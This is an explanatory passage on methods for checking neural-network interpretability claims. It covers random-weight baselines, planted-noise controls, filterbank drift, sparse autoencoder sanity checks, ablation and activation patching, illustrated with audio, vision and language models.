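The proof does not depend on how the weights arose. For a random filter like those above, a tone at the peak frequency gives 5.4 times the activation of an input that spreads the same energy evenly. If the strongest frequency is zero, the best input is a constant. Without the wrapping, a tone is still close to the best input, and the remaining gap shrinks as the input grows. An optimised input for such a unit would therefore look like a clean tone even before training, so its shape alone does not show that the unit learned to detect a tone.

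Saxe and colleagues also measured how well random filters work in practice, by training only a classifier on top of them. On a greyscale version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best network with random filters classified 53.2% of images correctly, and the best trained network 59.5%. Training improved every architecture, but many trained networks did worse than networks with random filters and better filter and pooling sizes. Saxe and colleagues suggest routinely reporting the random-weight result to separate the architecture's contribution from that of learning.

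Pons and Serra (2018), in *Randomly Weighted CNNs for (Music) Audio Classification*, did this for sound. They ran recordings through untrained convolutional networks, averaged each feature map over the clip and trained a standard classifier on the averages. The best accuracies, with about 3,500 averages per clip, were:

| Task | MFCC features | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
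| Music genre, 10 classes | 53.4% | 59.7% | 82.1% |
| Ballroom rhythm, 13 classes | 63.3% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| Urban sounds, 10 classes | 65.5% | 70.7% | 73% |

The MFCC baseline had only 120 numbers per clip, so part of the untrained networks' lead over it may come from using more numbers. The trained genre network also learned from a much larger music collection, which widens its lead. Still, if a classifier could read rhythm from a trained network's activations with 90% accuracy, that would be almost no evidence of what the network learned, because the untrained rhythm network's design already captures most of what the task needs. It has filters of several lengths that slide along the loudness curve.

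A control can also be flawed. Pons and Serra repeated an earlier experiment with an untrained network that used batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from all the clips in a batch. Accuracy was highest when each batch contained 100 songs of one genre, because the shared rescaling revealed the genre. They left batch normalisation out of the main study.

Untrained filterbanks also vary by chance in how much energy they let through. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2023) calculated this variation in *Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio* for a bank of J random filters with T weights each. If the weights are suitably scaled, the output has the same energy as the input on average. The typical deviation from that average is √(2/(JT)) for a single click and about √(1/J) for a steady tone. With 40 filters of 400 weights each, that is 1% for the click and 16% for the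 tone.

This affects plots that add up the responses of a whole layer, like those of the English, German and French recognisers. In an untrained layer of this size, two or three of the 200 separate frequencies would deviate from the average by more than 40%, so a few small bumps and dips are not evidence of learning. According to Haider and colleagues, banks of many short filters are the most stable. In their preliminary experiments, training did not compensate for the instability, but they say this needs further study.

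### A planted answer

Another control is to add a known feature to the training data and check whether it appears in the plot. Loweimi, Bell and Renals (2020), in *On the Robustness and Training Dynamics of Raw Waveform Models*, did this with speech recognisers trained on TIMIT, a small corpus of spoken sentences. They added noise with the same total power as the speech, but only at 1.2–1.6 kHz and 1.8–2.1 kHz, which left a clean 200 Hz gap between the two bands. They trained one network with unrestricted first-layer filters and another with SincNet filters. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they plotted the average frequency response of all the filters in the layer.

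After one epoch, SincNet's average filter response was already lower in roughly the noisy bands and higher in the gap between them, while the unrestricted filters did not separate noisy from clean frequencies. After about ten epochs, both networks' average responses were reliably lower in the noisy bands. By epoch 20, the unrestricted filters had sharper edges than SincNet's because they have more weights to adjust.

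Neither random starting weights nor the architecture would produce dips at these two bands in particular, so the dips must come from the training data. The experiment also shows that the average response is a valid measurement, because it revealed a known feature of the data at the right frequencies and in enough detail to show a narrow gap. The experiment does not show that the dips were necessary, since later layers might have handled the noise just as well without them.

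Loweimi and colleagues also connect the filters with performance. For a recogniser trained on 81 hours of read news, they measured the distance between the average response at each epoch and the one at the last epoch. This distance had a correlation of 0.88 with the word error rate on one test set, 0.95 with the word error rate on another, and 0.99 with the training loss.

These correlations are weak evidence, because both quantities fall quickly at first and then level off. The distance has to end at zero, since the last epoch is the reference. Suppose the word error rate over five epochs is 20, 14, 11, 10 and 10%, and a cup of coffee is 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 degrees above room temperature at the same times. The correlation is above 0.99, even though the coffee doesn't affect the network. To test whether changes in the filters cause the improvement, one could freeze the filters after the first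 epoch, train the rest of the network as usual and compare the final error rate with that of a fully trained network.

### The same profile from random labels

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, ran a freezing experiment of this kind on image networks. They first computed an energy profile for each trained layer, which measures the layer's sensitivity to each principal component of small image patches. For photographs, these components correspond closely to spatial frequencies. Reordering or rotating the filters doesn't change the profile, so the filters don't need to be sorted.

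The trained networks had similar profiles. For networks of the same design that started from different random weights, the correlations between profiles were 0.97 to 0.99. Between two designs, VGG and ResNet, they were 0.80 to 0.92, and networks trained on different datasets also had similar profiles. All the trained networks were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, while the untrained profile was nearly flat. One possible explanation is that intermediate frequencies are the best for recognising objects.

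Two controls contradict the idea that the first layer's profile is an adaptation to recognising classes. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random weights, deep networks performed almost as well as with a trained one. When they replaced the labels with random ones, which left no real classes to recognise and meant the network could only memorise its training images, the profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from true labels.

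Their explanation combines the statistics of the images with the way gradient descent works. In a simple linear network, the sensitivity to a component after t training steps is approximately proportional to

|1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ| / λ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the typical size of the component in the patches. The labels do not appear in the formula. It assumes that they are uncorrelated with each component, apart from accidental correlations in a finite dataset, which grow in proportion to λ. A least-squares fit divides such a correlation by the variance λ², so the final weight is proportional to 1/λ. Strong components get there much sooner than weak ones. With η = 0.005, the formula gives:

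| Training steps | Strong component (λ = 10) | Medium (λ = 1) | Weak (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

After 100 steps the layer is most sensitive to the medium component, because sensitivity to the strong one has already reached its low final value and sensitivity to the weak one has hardly begun to grow. In photographs, low spatial frequencies are strong and high ones weak, so sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies. With unlimited training the layer would equalise all components, which is called whitening, but real networks stop partway. The formula's correlations with the profiles of real networks were 0.90 to 0.96, although Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps that fitted best.

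Whitening might also explain the dips in the planted-noise experiment. The added noise makes two bands louder, and a layer that partly whitens its input becomes less sensitive to loud frequencies, whether or not they are useful. Training on random labels would help separate the explanations, but Loweimi and colleagues don't report doing this. If the dips also appeared with random labels, the network could not be producing them by avoiding noise to improve recognition.

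True labels may influence an audio filterbank more than they influence the first layer of an image network. When Chowers and Weiss sorted images into ten classes by their energy in one component, the correlation between the true-label and random-label profiles fell to about zero. Speech sounds also differ in this way, since an "s" has much more high-frequency energy than a vowel.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain why later layers can work with random filters. Many image networks follow a convolution with a pointwise one, which forms weighted sums of the feature maps at each position. When nothing nonlinear comes between them, the two steps are equivalent to a single convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the original filters. For example, subtracting the filter (0.3, 0.7) from (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.6, −0.6), which detects differences between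 neighbouring values.

Researchers froze all the spatial filters at random values, not only those in the first layer. On CIFAR-10, networks that used pointwise convolutions to combine the spatial filters' outputs lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while the other networks lost at least 16. A small network with enough of these combinations reached 91.9% accuracy with frozen filters, slightly above the 91.6% it reached with trained ones. First-layer weights that look like noise therefore don't prove that training failed, because the useful filters may exist only as combinations of them.

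### Filters that stay near their starting point

Random weights are the wrong comparison for a network that started from a designed filterbank. Several studies found that LEAF's Gabor filters barely moved from their mel-scale start, which could mean that the mel scale was already right. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested this in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn* by starting the same front end from four different filterbanks.

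Each of the four sets had 40 filters. The first followed the mel scale and the second the Bark scale, which is also based on hearing. The third was linear, with evenly spaced filters of equal width, and the fourth had random centre frequencies. The two tasks were detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species, whose calls lie mostly between 800 Hz and 8 kHz.

To measure how far a filter moved, Anderson and colleagues treated its frequency response before and after training as two probability distributions, P and Q, and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance:

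√(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)), where M = (P + Q)/2 and D(A‖B) = Σ A log₂(A/B)

The distance is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. The table gives the mean distance over the filters, along with the scores for a fixed and a trained filterbank. The F1 score for speech detection combines missed speech and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Start | Distance, speech | F1, fixed / trained | Distance, birds | Accuracy, fixed / trained |
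|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.841 / 0.862 | 0.43 | 71.6% / 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.826 / 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.4% / 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.834 / 0.860 | 0.30 | 70.8% / 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.802 / 0.807 | 0.51 | 68.1% / 71.5% |

Every trained filterbank still resembled its starting point except the one with a random start on the birds task, which drifted towards even spacing. The linear start gave the best results on both tasks. A filterbank that looks mel-like after training on birdsong may therefore reflect only its starting point, rather than show that mel spacing suits the task.

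The distances need careful interpretation because moving a filter by 50 Hz changes its response almost completely if it is 20 Hz wide and hardly at all if it is 1,000 Hz wide. Anderson and colleagues point out that small shifts of the narrow low-frequency filters account for much of the mel filterbank's distance on the speech task.

They blame the optimisation, arguing that successful training would bring all four starts to similar scores. Later layers may instead make up for a poor filterbank, leaving little to gain from moving the filters. The results on the birds task fit this explanation, since the trained scores lie within two percentage points of each other. On the speech task, however, the random start stayed far behind, so better filters were available and training failed to find them. An ordinary mel spectrogram with logarithmic energies reached an F1 score of 0.847 on that task,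 higher than any of the fixed filterbanks.

The training objective also affects where the filters end up. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, trained LEAF and SincNet front ends with 64 filters on a large collection of sounds, once with labels and once without, using a contrastive method. With labels, the centre frequencies ended on a scale similar to their initial one. Without labels, LEAF's filters moved much further from the mel scale, even when they had started on it, and ended up almost evenly spaced. LEAF's Gabor design therefore does not prevent the filters from moving.

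Contrastive networks with a random start scored slightly higher on spoken commands than those with a mel start (76.1% against 75.0% for LEAF), but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) nevertheless cites the lack of movement in LEAF's filters as a reason to develop a front end that adjusts its filters to the incoming sound.

Unrestricted filters can also depend on how they are initialized. Haider and colleagues cite results on TIMIT in which a network on raw samples had a phone error rate of 29.2%. Fixing its filters to a mel-scale filterbank reduced this to 18.3%, and initializing them to that filterbank and then training them gave 17.8%, the same as an ordinary mel spectrogram. In the much larger audiobook experiment described earlier, random and gammatone initialization gave the same error rate. TIMIT has only about five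 hours of speech, so good initialization may matter mainly when data are scarce.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

Hidden activations need the same controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. A test with a 5% false alarm rate gives about 50 false findings when it is run 1,000 times on pure noise.

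The paper reproduces the effect with a randomised version of the language model BERT, in which some activation patterns appeared to track whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes that finding. Probes are harder to check, because they can do far better than guessing on a random network without any statistical error, as they did on the untrained audio networks.

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and count how many of them, b, score at least as high as the trained one. The probability of such a result by chance is then at most about

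p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper applies the test to BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for a review's sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already available in the vectors that represent the input words. For those layers, the probe supports the claim that the information is present, but not the claim that training put it there.

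Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of randomised copies of the same models. A language model described each feature from examples, and a score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed all information about the text.

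The trained and random models did differ in the variety of tokens that activated their features. In the trained models, features in deeper layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A random network can pass on the identity of a word, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. The same comparison with a random model is worth making for a convincing "laughter" feature in a speech model, since laughter is distinctive in the sound itself.

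In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the autoencoders could recover known directions. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real models. All four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%.

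They also randomised the autoencoder instead of the network under study. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit facts, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Good scores on these usual tests are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. In one of the baselines, though, training could still move each feature's direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random start stayed at 0.8 or above. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length could be learned, so that baseline doesn't show that purely random directions would score as well.

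### Controls to publish with a weight plot

The easiest control is to plot the same filters before training, with the same padding, smoothing, colour scale and sorting. This takes seconds if someone saved the starting weights. If they weren't saved but the network started from random weights, shuffling the weights within each trained filter gives a reasonable substitute.

To make the comparison less dependent on visual judgment, one can compute the share of each filter's power in its strongest tenth of frequencies, average it over the layer, and repeat this for 20 layers of shuffled filters. If the trained layer's average is higher than all 20 shuffled averages, the formula above gives p = 1/21. This shows that the weights are not noise, but showing that the pattern recurs requires a second training run from different random initial weights.

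Two further controls each need a full training run. The first trains the network on random labels until it memorises the data, which shows which features of the plot can appear without a real task. The second plants a band in the data to test whether the plot can reveal a known feature. The band should be louder for some labels than for others, because the plot would then show a dip at the band if the weights whiten the input, and a peak if they reflect how useful the band is to the task.

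Shuffled weights are too weak a control for filters initialized from a designed filterbank, because those filters would pass the test even before training. The plot needs to show the initial filters next to the trained ones, along with the filters from a second run initialized on a different frequency scale. If the two runs end with different filter spacings but equal scores, the data did not determine the spacing.

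## Testing whether the network uses what the plot shows

A filter can pass all of these controls and still make no difference to the network's output, because later layers may not use it or another filter may carry the same information. Testing whether it matters requires changing either the sound or something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

### Removing a frequency band from the input

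For the instrument network with the 440 Hz filter, the simplest test changes only the recordings:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on unaltered test recordings.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each recording, set the values between, say, 420 and 460 Hz to zero, and transform back.
3. Measure the accuracy on the altered recordings.
4. Repeat with other bands of the same width and similar energy.

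If removing the 440 Hz band lowers accuracy by ten percentage points and removing any other single band lowers it by one, the network relies on something in the 440 Hz band. The drop may not be due to the plotted filter, because every other filter that passes 440 Hz loses the same input. If accuracy does not fall, the network does not need the band for these recordings, though it might still use the band when other cues are missing.

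Step 4 is necessary because the network may never have received a sound with a gap in its spectrum. It may make mistakes for that reason alone, whichever band is missing.

### Ablating a filter

Ablation leaves the sound alone and replaces the filter's activation with another value. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list three common choices: zero, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation from another input. Suppose a filter's activation is 9 for every violin and 11 for every flute, and the dataset has equal numbers of both. The network subtracts 10 from this activation to get its flute score. For a flute recording, the choices give:

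| Replacement | Filter's activation | Flute score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
| Value from a violin | 9 | −1 |

Zero ablation lowers the score by 11, but 10 of that comes from a constant that doesn't depend on the instrument. Mean ablation removes only the part that varies between instruments. Substituting the violin's value also shows that the difference pushes the answer in the expected direction.

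In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting feature maps to their mean damaged an image network significantly more than setting them to zero. This may be because ReLU units are often inactive. For example, if a unit's activation is 0 for 90% of inputs and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes.

If ablating a filter reduces accuracy sharply, and ablating other filters reduces it much less, the trained network depends on that filter for the task. If accuracy stays the same, another filter may be performing the same function.

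### Activation patching

Replacing an activation with its value from another input is the basis of activation patching. To test whether a filter helps to tell violins from flutes, one can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a violin and a flute recording with the same pitch and loudness.
2. Run the network on both and record the difference between the violin score and the flute score.
3. Run it on the flute again, but insert the filter's activation from the violin run.
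4. Measure how far the score difference moves towards its value for the violin.
5. Repeat in the opposite direction and with many other pairs.

If the score difference is 4 for the violin, −4 for the flute and −1 after patching, the patch has moved it 3 of the 8 points from the flute's value to the violin's, or 37.5%. But if the violin recording were also louder, the patch would transfer the loudness too, and the change in score might have nothing to do with timbre.

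Patching 1,024 filters one at a time takes 1,024 extra runs per pair. Attribution patching, which Cirillo and colleagues also describe, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f · (f(x̃) − f(x))

Here M is the output measure, f(x) is the activation in the run under study, and f(x̃) is the same activation in the other run. The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, so it can miss effects that only large changes produce.

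### A test for the pitch tracker

CREPE's filter plot suggested that the first layer locates overtones rather than the fundamental. As an illustration, the following test would check whether the network's pitch estimates depend on them. The test sounds are variants of a 200 Hz note with overtones at 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz. The table gives the pitch that each hypothesis predicts:

| Sound | Relies on overtones | Relies on the fundamental | Either is enough |
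|---|---|---|---|
| Complete note | 200 Hz | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |
| Fundamental removed | 200 Hz | 400 Hz or unclear | 200 Hz |
| Overtones removed | Wrong or unclear | 200 Hz | 200 Hz |
| 200 Hz fundamental with overtones at 500, 750 and 1,000 Hz | 250 Hz | 200 Hz | No clear prediction |

The mixed sound in the last row gives the most convincing evidence. Every altered sound has a timbre that may not have appeared in training, so a wrong estimate after a removal could just be an error caused by the unfamiliar timbre. But that would not explain an estimate of exactly 250 Hz. The two predictions for this sound are almost four semitones apart, or about 19 of the network's pitch steps.

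The test doesn't show which filters are responsible. To find out, one could run the network on the complete 200 Hz note and replace the activations of all filters that peak above 600 Hz with their values from a 250 Hz note. If the estimate moves to 250 Hz, these filters are enough to set the pitch. One should first remove the fundamental from the 250 Hz note, because these filters may let some of it through and the patch should transfer only overtones.

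### When two units carry the same information

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that the network uses. Suppose the output is y = max(h₁, h₂), and both units equal 1 when a violin plays. Setting either unit alone to zero leaves y at 1, so neither seems to matter, but setting both to zero lowers y to 0.

Adding up the effects of removing each unit separately can also overstate their combined effect. If y = min(h₁, h₂), removing either unit reduces the output from 1 to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, but removing both units reduces the output by only 1.

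*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a motor area in each half of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended.

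One can ablate units in pairs, but 64 filters form 2,016 pairs and 1,024 filters form 523,776, and three or more filters may share the same information. Another option is to remove the information from all units at once. If it lies along a direction d of length 1, each vector of activations h becomes

h − (d·h)d

For h = (1, 1) and d = (1, 1)/√2, the result is (0, 0), so this removes the violin signal from both units in one step. It also removes anything else along d.

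*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this after a test on a language model. One unit clearly distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words, but ablating it changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction error). The paper attributes this to redundancy and warns that single-unit ablation systematically understates a unit's importance in such networks.

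### Selective units and important units

If clear responses were a good guide to reliance, ablating the most selective units should do the most damage. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index:

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 6 for violins and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that only one class activates the unit.

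They then ablated units one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger ImageNet network, selective feature maps were also no more important than others.

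The index measures selectivity for whole classes. A 440 Hz filter is selective for a feature of the sound, and its class selectivity may be low because many instruments play that note. Morcos and colleagues say that their results may not apply to selectivity for features.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to single classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that cuts the accuracy for one class from 80% to 30% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit does little damage to overall accuracy, but found that a unit's selectivity predicts damage to particular classes reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, gives a correlation of only about 0.22 between the two, because some highly selective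 units were critical for a class but many were unimportant.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity, instead of ablating single units. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested. Networks can therefore do these tasks with few selective units. But a network trained without the penalty may still rely on its selective units, because the penalty makes training find a different solution.

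*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) describes a 50-unit recurrent network that has to discriminate between stimuli over time. Removing about 20 units with fast oscillations left accuracy high, while the slow units mattered more. The two units whose individual removal lowered accuracy most, though only slightly, were not part of the "time cell" sequence that stands out in the activity plots.

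*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attention heads in language models with brain signals from people doing the same task. How well a head matched the brain signals did not correlate with how much it contributed to the model's performance.

Selective units can also affect a network's output, especially as a group. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces made the model worse at recognizing faces. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units in the "face" direction made it report a face for nearly all stimuli.

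The information may also move before the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies patching to vision transformers that count objects in an image. Patching the extra object's activation from a two-object run into a one-object run changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, the count depended on the activation of the object that appeared in both images. Patching that activation from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the count from 2 to 1.

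### Patching in audio networks

Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate activation patching on an image transformer that they adapted to classify spectrograms. It recognises 50 classes of environmental sound with 88% accuracy. They ran it on spectrograms of a vacuum cleaner and of rain, and it classified both correctly. Then they inserted activations from the vacuum cleaner run into the rain run, one fully connected module at a time.

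Patching the module in the first block raised the vacuum cleaner score from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the modules in the second and third blocks had the same effect, but patching later ones did not. Cirillo and colleagues conclude that the early layers cause the vacuum cleaner prediction.

The example covers only one pair of sounds. Each patch also replaced a whole module's output, which may contain almost everything that distinguishes the two recordings, from loudness to rhythm, so the example doesn't show whether the network uses a particular feature such as the motor's hum. To test that, one could patch from a vacuum cleaner recording without the hum. A patch from a second rain recording would show how much the procedure itself disturbs the network.

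Recurrent layers need a slightly different procedure because each activation affects the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) replaces a unit's activations over the whole sentence. The network turns recordings from electrodes in one person's brain into a mel spectrogram, using a convolutional layer followed by three GRU layers. The participant spoke, mimed and imagined the same 100 sentences, so activations can be patched between versions of the same sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) draws a different conclusion from each direction of patching. If patching activations from spoken sentences into imagined ones improves the output, those activations are sufficient for the improvement. If patching activations from imagined sentences into spoken ones makes the output worse,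 the activations they replaced were necessary.

Patching can also show that information is present but unused. *Beyond Text Following* (2026) studies models that take both audio and text and often follow the text when the two conflict. In one model, the audio-supported answer could still be decoded from late layers with a linear probe, with a score of about 0.89. The researchers then took activations from a run in which the model had followed the same audio and patched them in at the last position before the answer. This recovered the audio-supported answer across models and tasks.

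Patching at the audio positions never recovered that answer. Both runs used the same audio, so there was little or nothing to transfer. This result is therefore a check on the procedure and does not show that the audio positions are unimportant.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) applies the method to prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, which can distinguish a question from a statement. Patching the answer position at layer 26 of one model shifted its output as expected in both directions, while patching the same position at layer 1 had almost no effect. According to the paper, the layer 1 result shows that swapping activations does not disturb the model in general. That control may be too easy to pass, because the answer position can have taken in little of the audio by layer 1, and the two activations may be nearly identical. Patching at layer 26 from another recording with the same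 prosody would be a stricter test. When the researchers replaced the activations at all positions in layer 26, the output sometimes shifted the opposite way.

### Internal states that never occur naturally

Ablation and patching can create combinations of activations that no real input produces. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, always have the same value, and a later unit computes ReLU(h₂ − h₁). The later unit is then zero on every real input. Setting h₁ to zero when both are 1 raises the later unit to 1, which may change the output. That change would come from the mismatch between h₁ and h₂, not from the loss of whatever h₁ represents.

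The rest of the network can also respond to an ablation in ways that hide its effect. Hu and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. They also report that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect overstates how much the birds need the region, because silencing it also disturbs the areas that receive its signals.

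Patching along a direction, rather than replacing whole units, brings a further problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Take a layer with two units and the output y = h₂. The first unit is 1 for violins and −1 for flutes, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the network ignores it. The second unit affects the output but is 0 for both instruments. Patching from a violin into a flute along a direction v of length 1 gives

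h_flute + (v·h_violin − v·h_flute)v

| Patch | Resulting activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The patch along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output because it converts a difference that normally has no effect on the output into activity in a unit that is otherwise inactive. Copying both units changes nothing. The patch's effect therefore doesn't show that the network represents the instrument along this direction.

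Makelov and colleagues found such misleading directions in language models, including one in a layer that earlier work had judged almost irrelevant to the task. They don't reject the method as a whole, because they also found a direction that carries the information the model uses and confirmed its role with further experiments. Other researchers dispute their interpretation of the misleading cases.

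*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains more generally why copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it. When orthogonal directions together make up the whole state, their separate effects add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole state. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction, as in the table, where effects of 1 and −1 add up to 0.

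This matters most for methods that train a direction to have a large effect, because training then tends to produce such directions. In one sentiment task, a trained direction changed a small language model's output three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz brought the effect close to that of replacing the whole input by changing only the training objective. They recommend always comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole state, which requires no training.

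### "Hallucination neurons" re-examined

Redundancy and small effects both appear in a recent dispute about language models. Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of units, which they called H-neurons, predicts and influences hallucinations (answers the model makes up). *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two other models with a stricter definition of a hallucination.

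In Gemma 3 4B, a probe that gives most units a weight of zero selected nine of 348,160 units on general trivia questions. Using these nine, it ranked a hallucinated answer and a correct one in the right order about 81% of the time, which supports the claim that the units carry information about hallucination.

The evidence for reliance was much weaker. Setting the nine units to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random units from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points. Cavus and colleagues report that the effect is statistically significant, but their test compares the model with and without the suppression, so it does not establish that the one-point difference from random units is real. In the second model, suppressing seven units reduced accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points.

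These effects are much smaller than those in the original work. Cavus and colleagues suggest that their stricter labels and the small number of selected units may explain the difference.

Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 units selected in Gemma were also correlated with units outside the selection, with an absolute correlation above 0.7. A probe of this kind tends to keep one unit from a correlated group and drop the others, and which unit it keeps can change with the training data. Suppressing the selected units leaves their near-duplicates in place, as in the max example, so the small effects may understate how much the model uses the shared information.

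An intervention can also seem to reveal a mechanism that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The results of an intervention therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network, just as they do for a plot or a probe.

### From an effect to an explanation

Even a reliable effect leaves open what the unit does. Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability research lacks general rules for getting from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism, and they propose a set of principles. For the pitch tracker, these would require a researcher to:

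- check whether the result depends on the method, such as the ablation value
- treat the single filter as only one candidate for what explains the behaviour, alongside groups of filters
- show that the network uses the overtone information, and not only that the layer contains it
- work out what the filters do, for example whether they measure the spacing of overtones or only signal that a note is present
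- find out how the components depend on each other
- test whether the explanation also holds for other sounds and newly trained networks

The hand-built replica of DEERNet shows why it matters to distinguish an effect from its explanation. The replica performed the task, but its success did not prove that the trained network works the same way. Hu and colleagues offer guidance rather than a formal logic, and their principles do not specify how large an effect has to be or how many alternatives a researcher has to rule out.

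Interventions can help identify a unit's role if they make its effect visible. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, changed single features of image models and converted the altered activations back into pictures. They then asked a language model to predict which of two new images would activate a feature more. For bird photographs and the image model DINOv3, accuracy was 66.3% when the language model saw only the top-activating images and 68.2% when it also saw the altered pictures. Showing it images with low activations instead of the altered pictures raised accuracy to 73.0%. On ImageNet, the altered pictures reduced accuracy for DINOv3.

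Researchers still disagree about whether they can explain most units in a large network. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units in the language model GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the model's units. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that labeling a unit with a main meaning can guarantee a complete picture of what it does.

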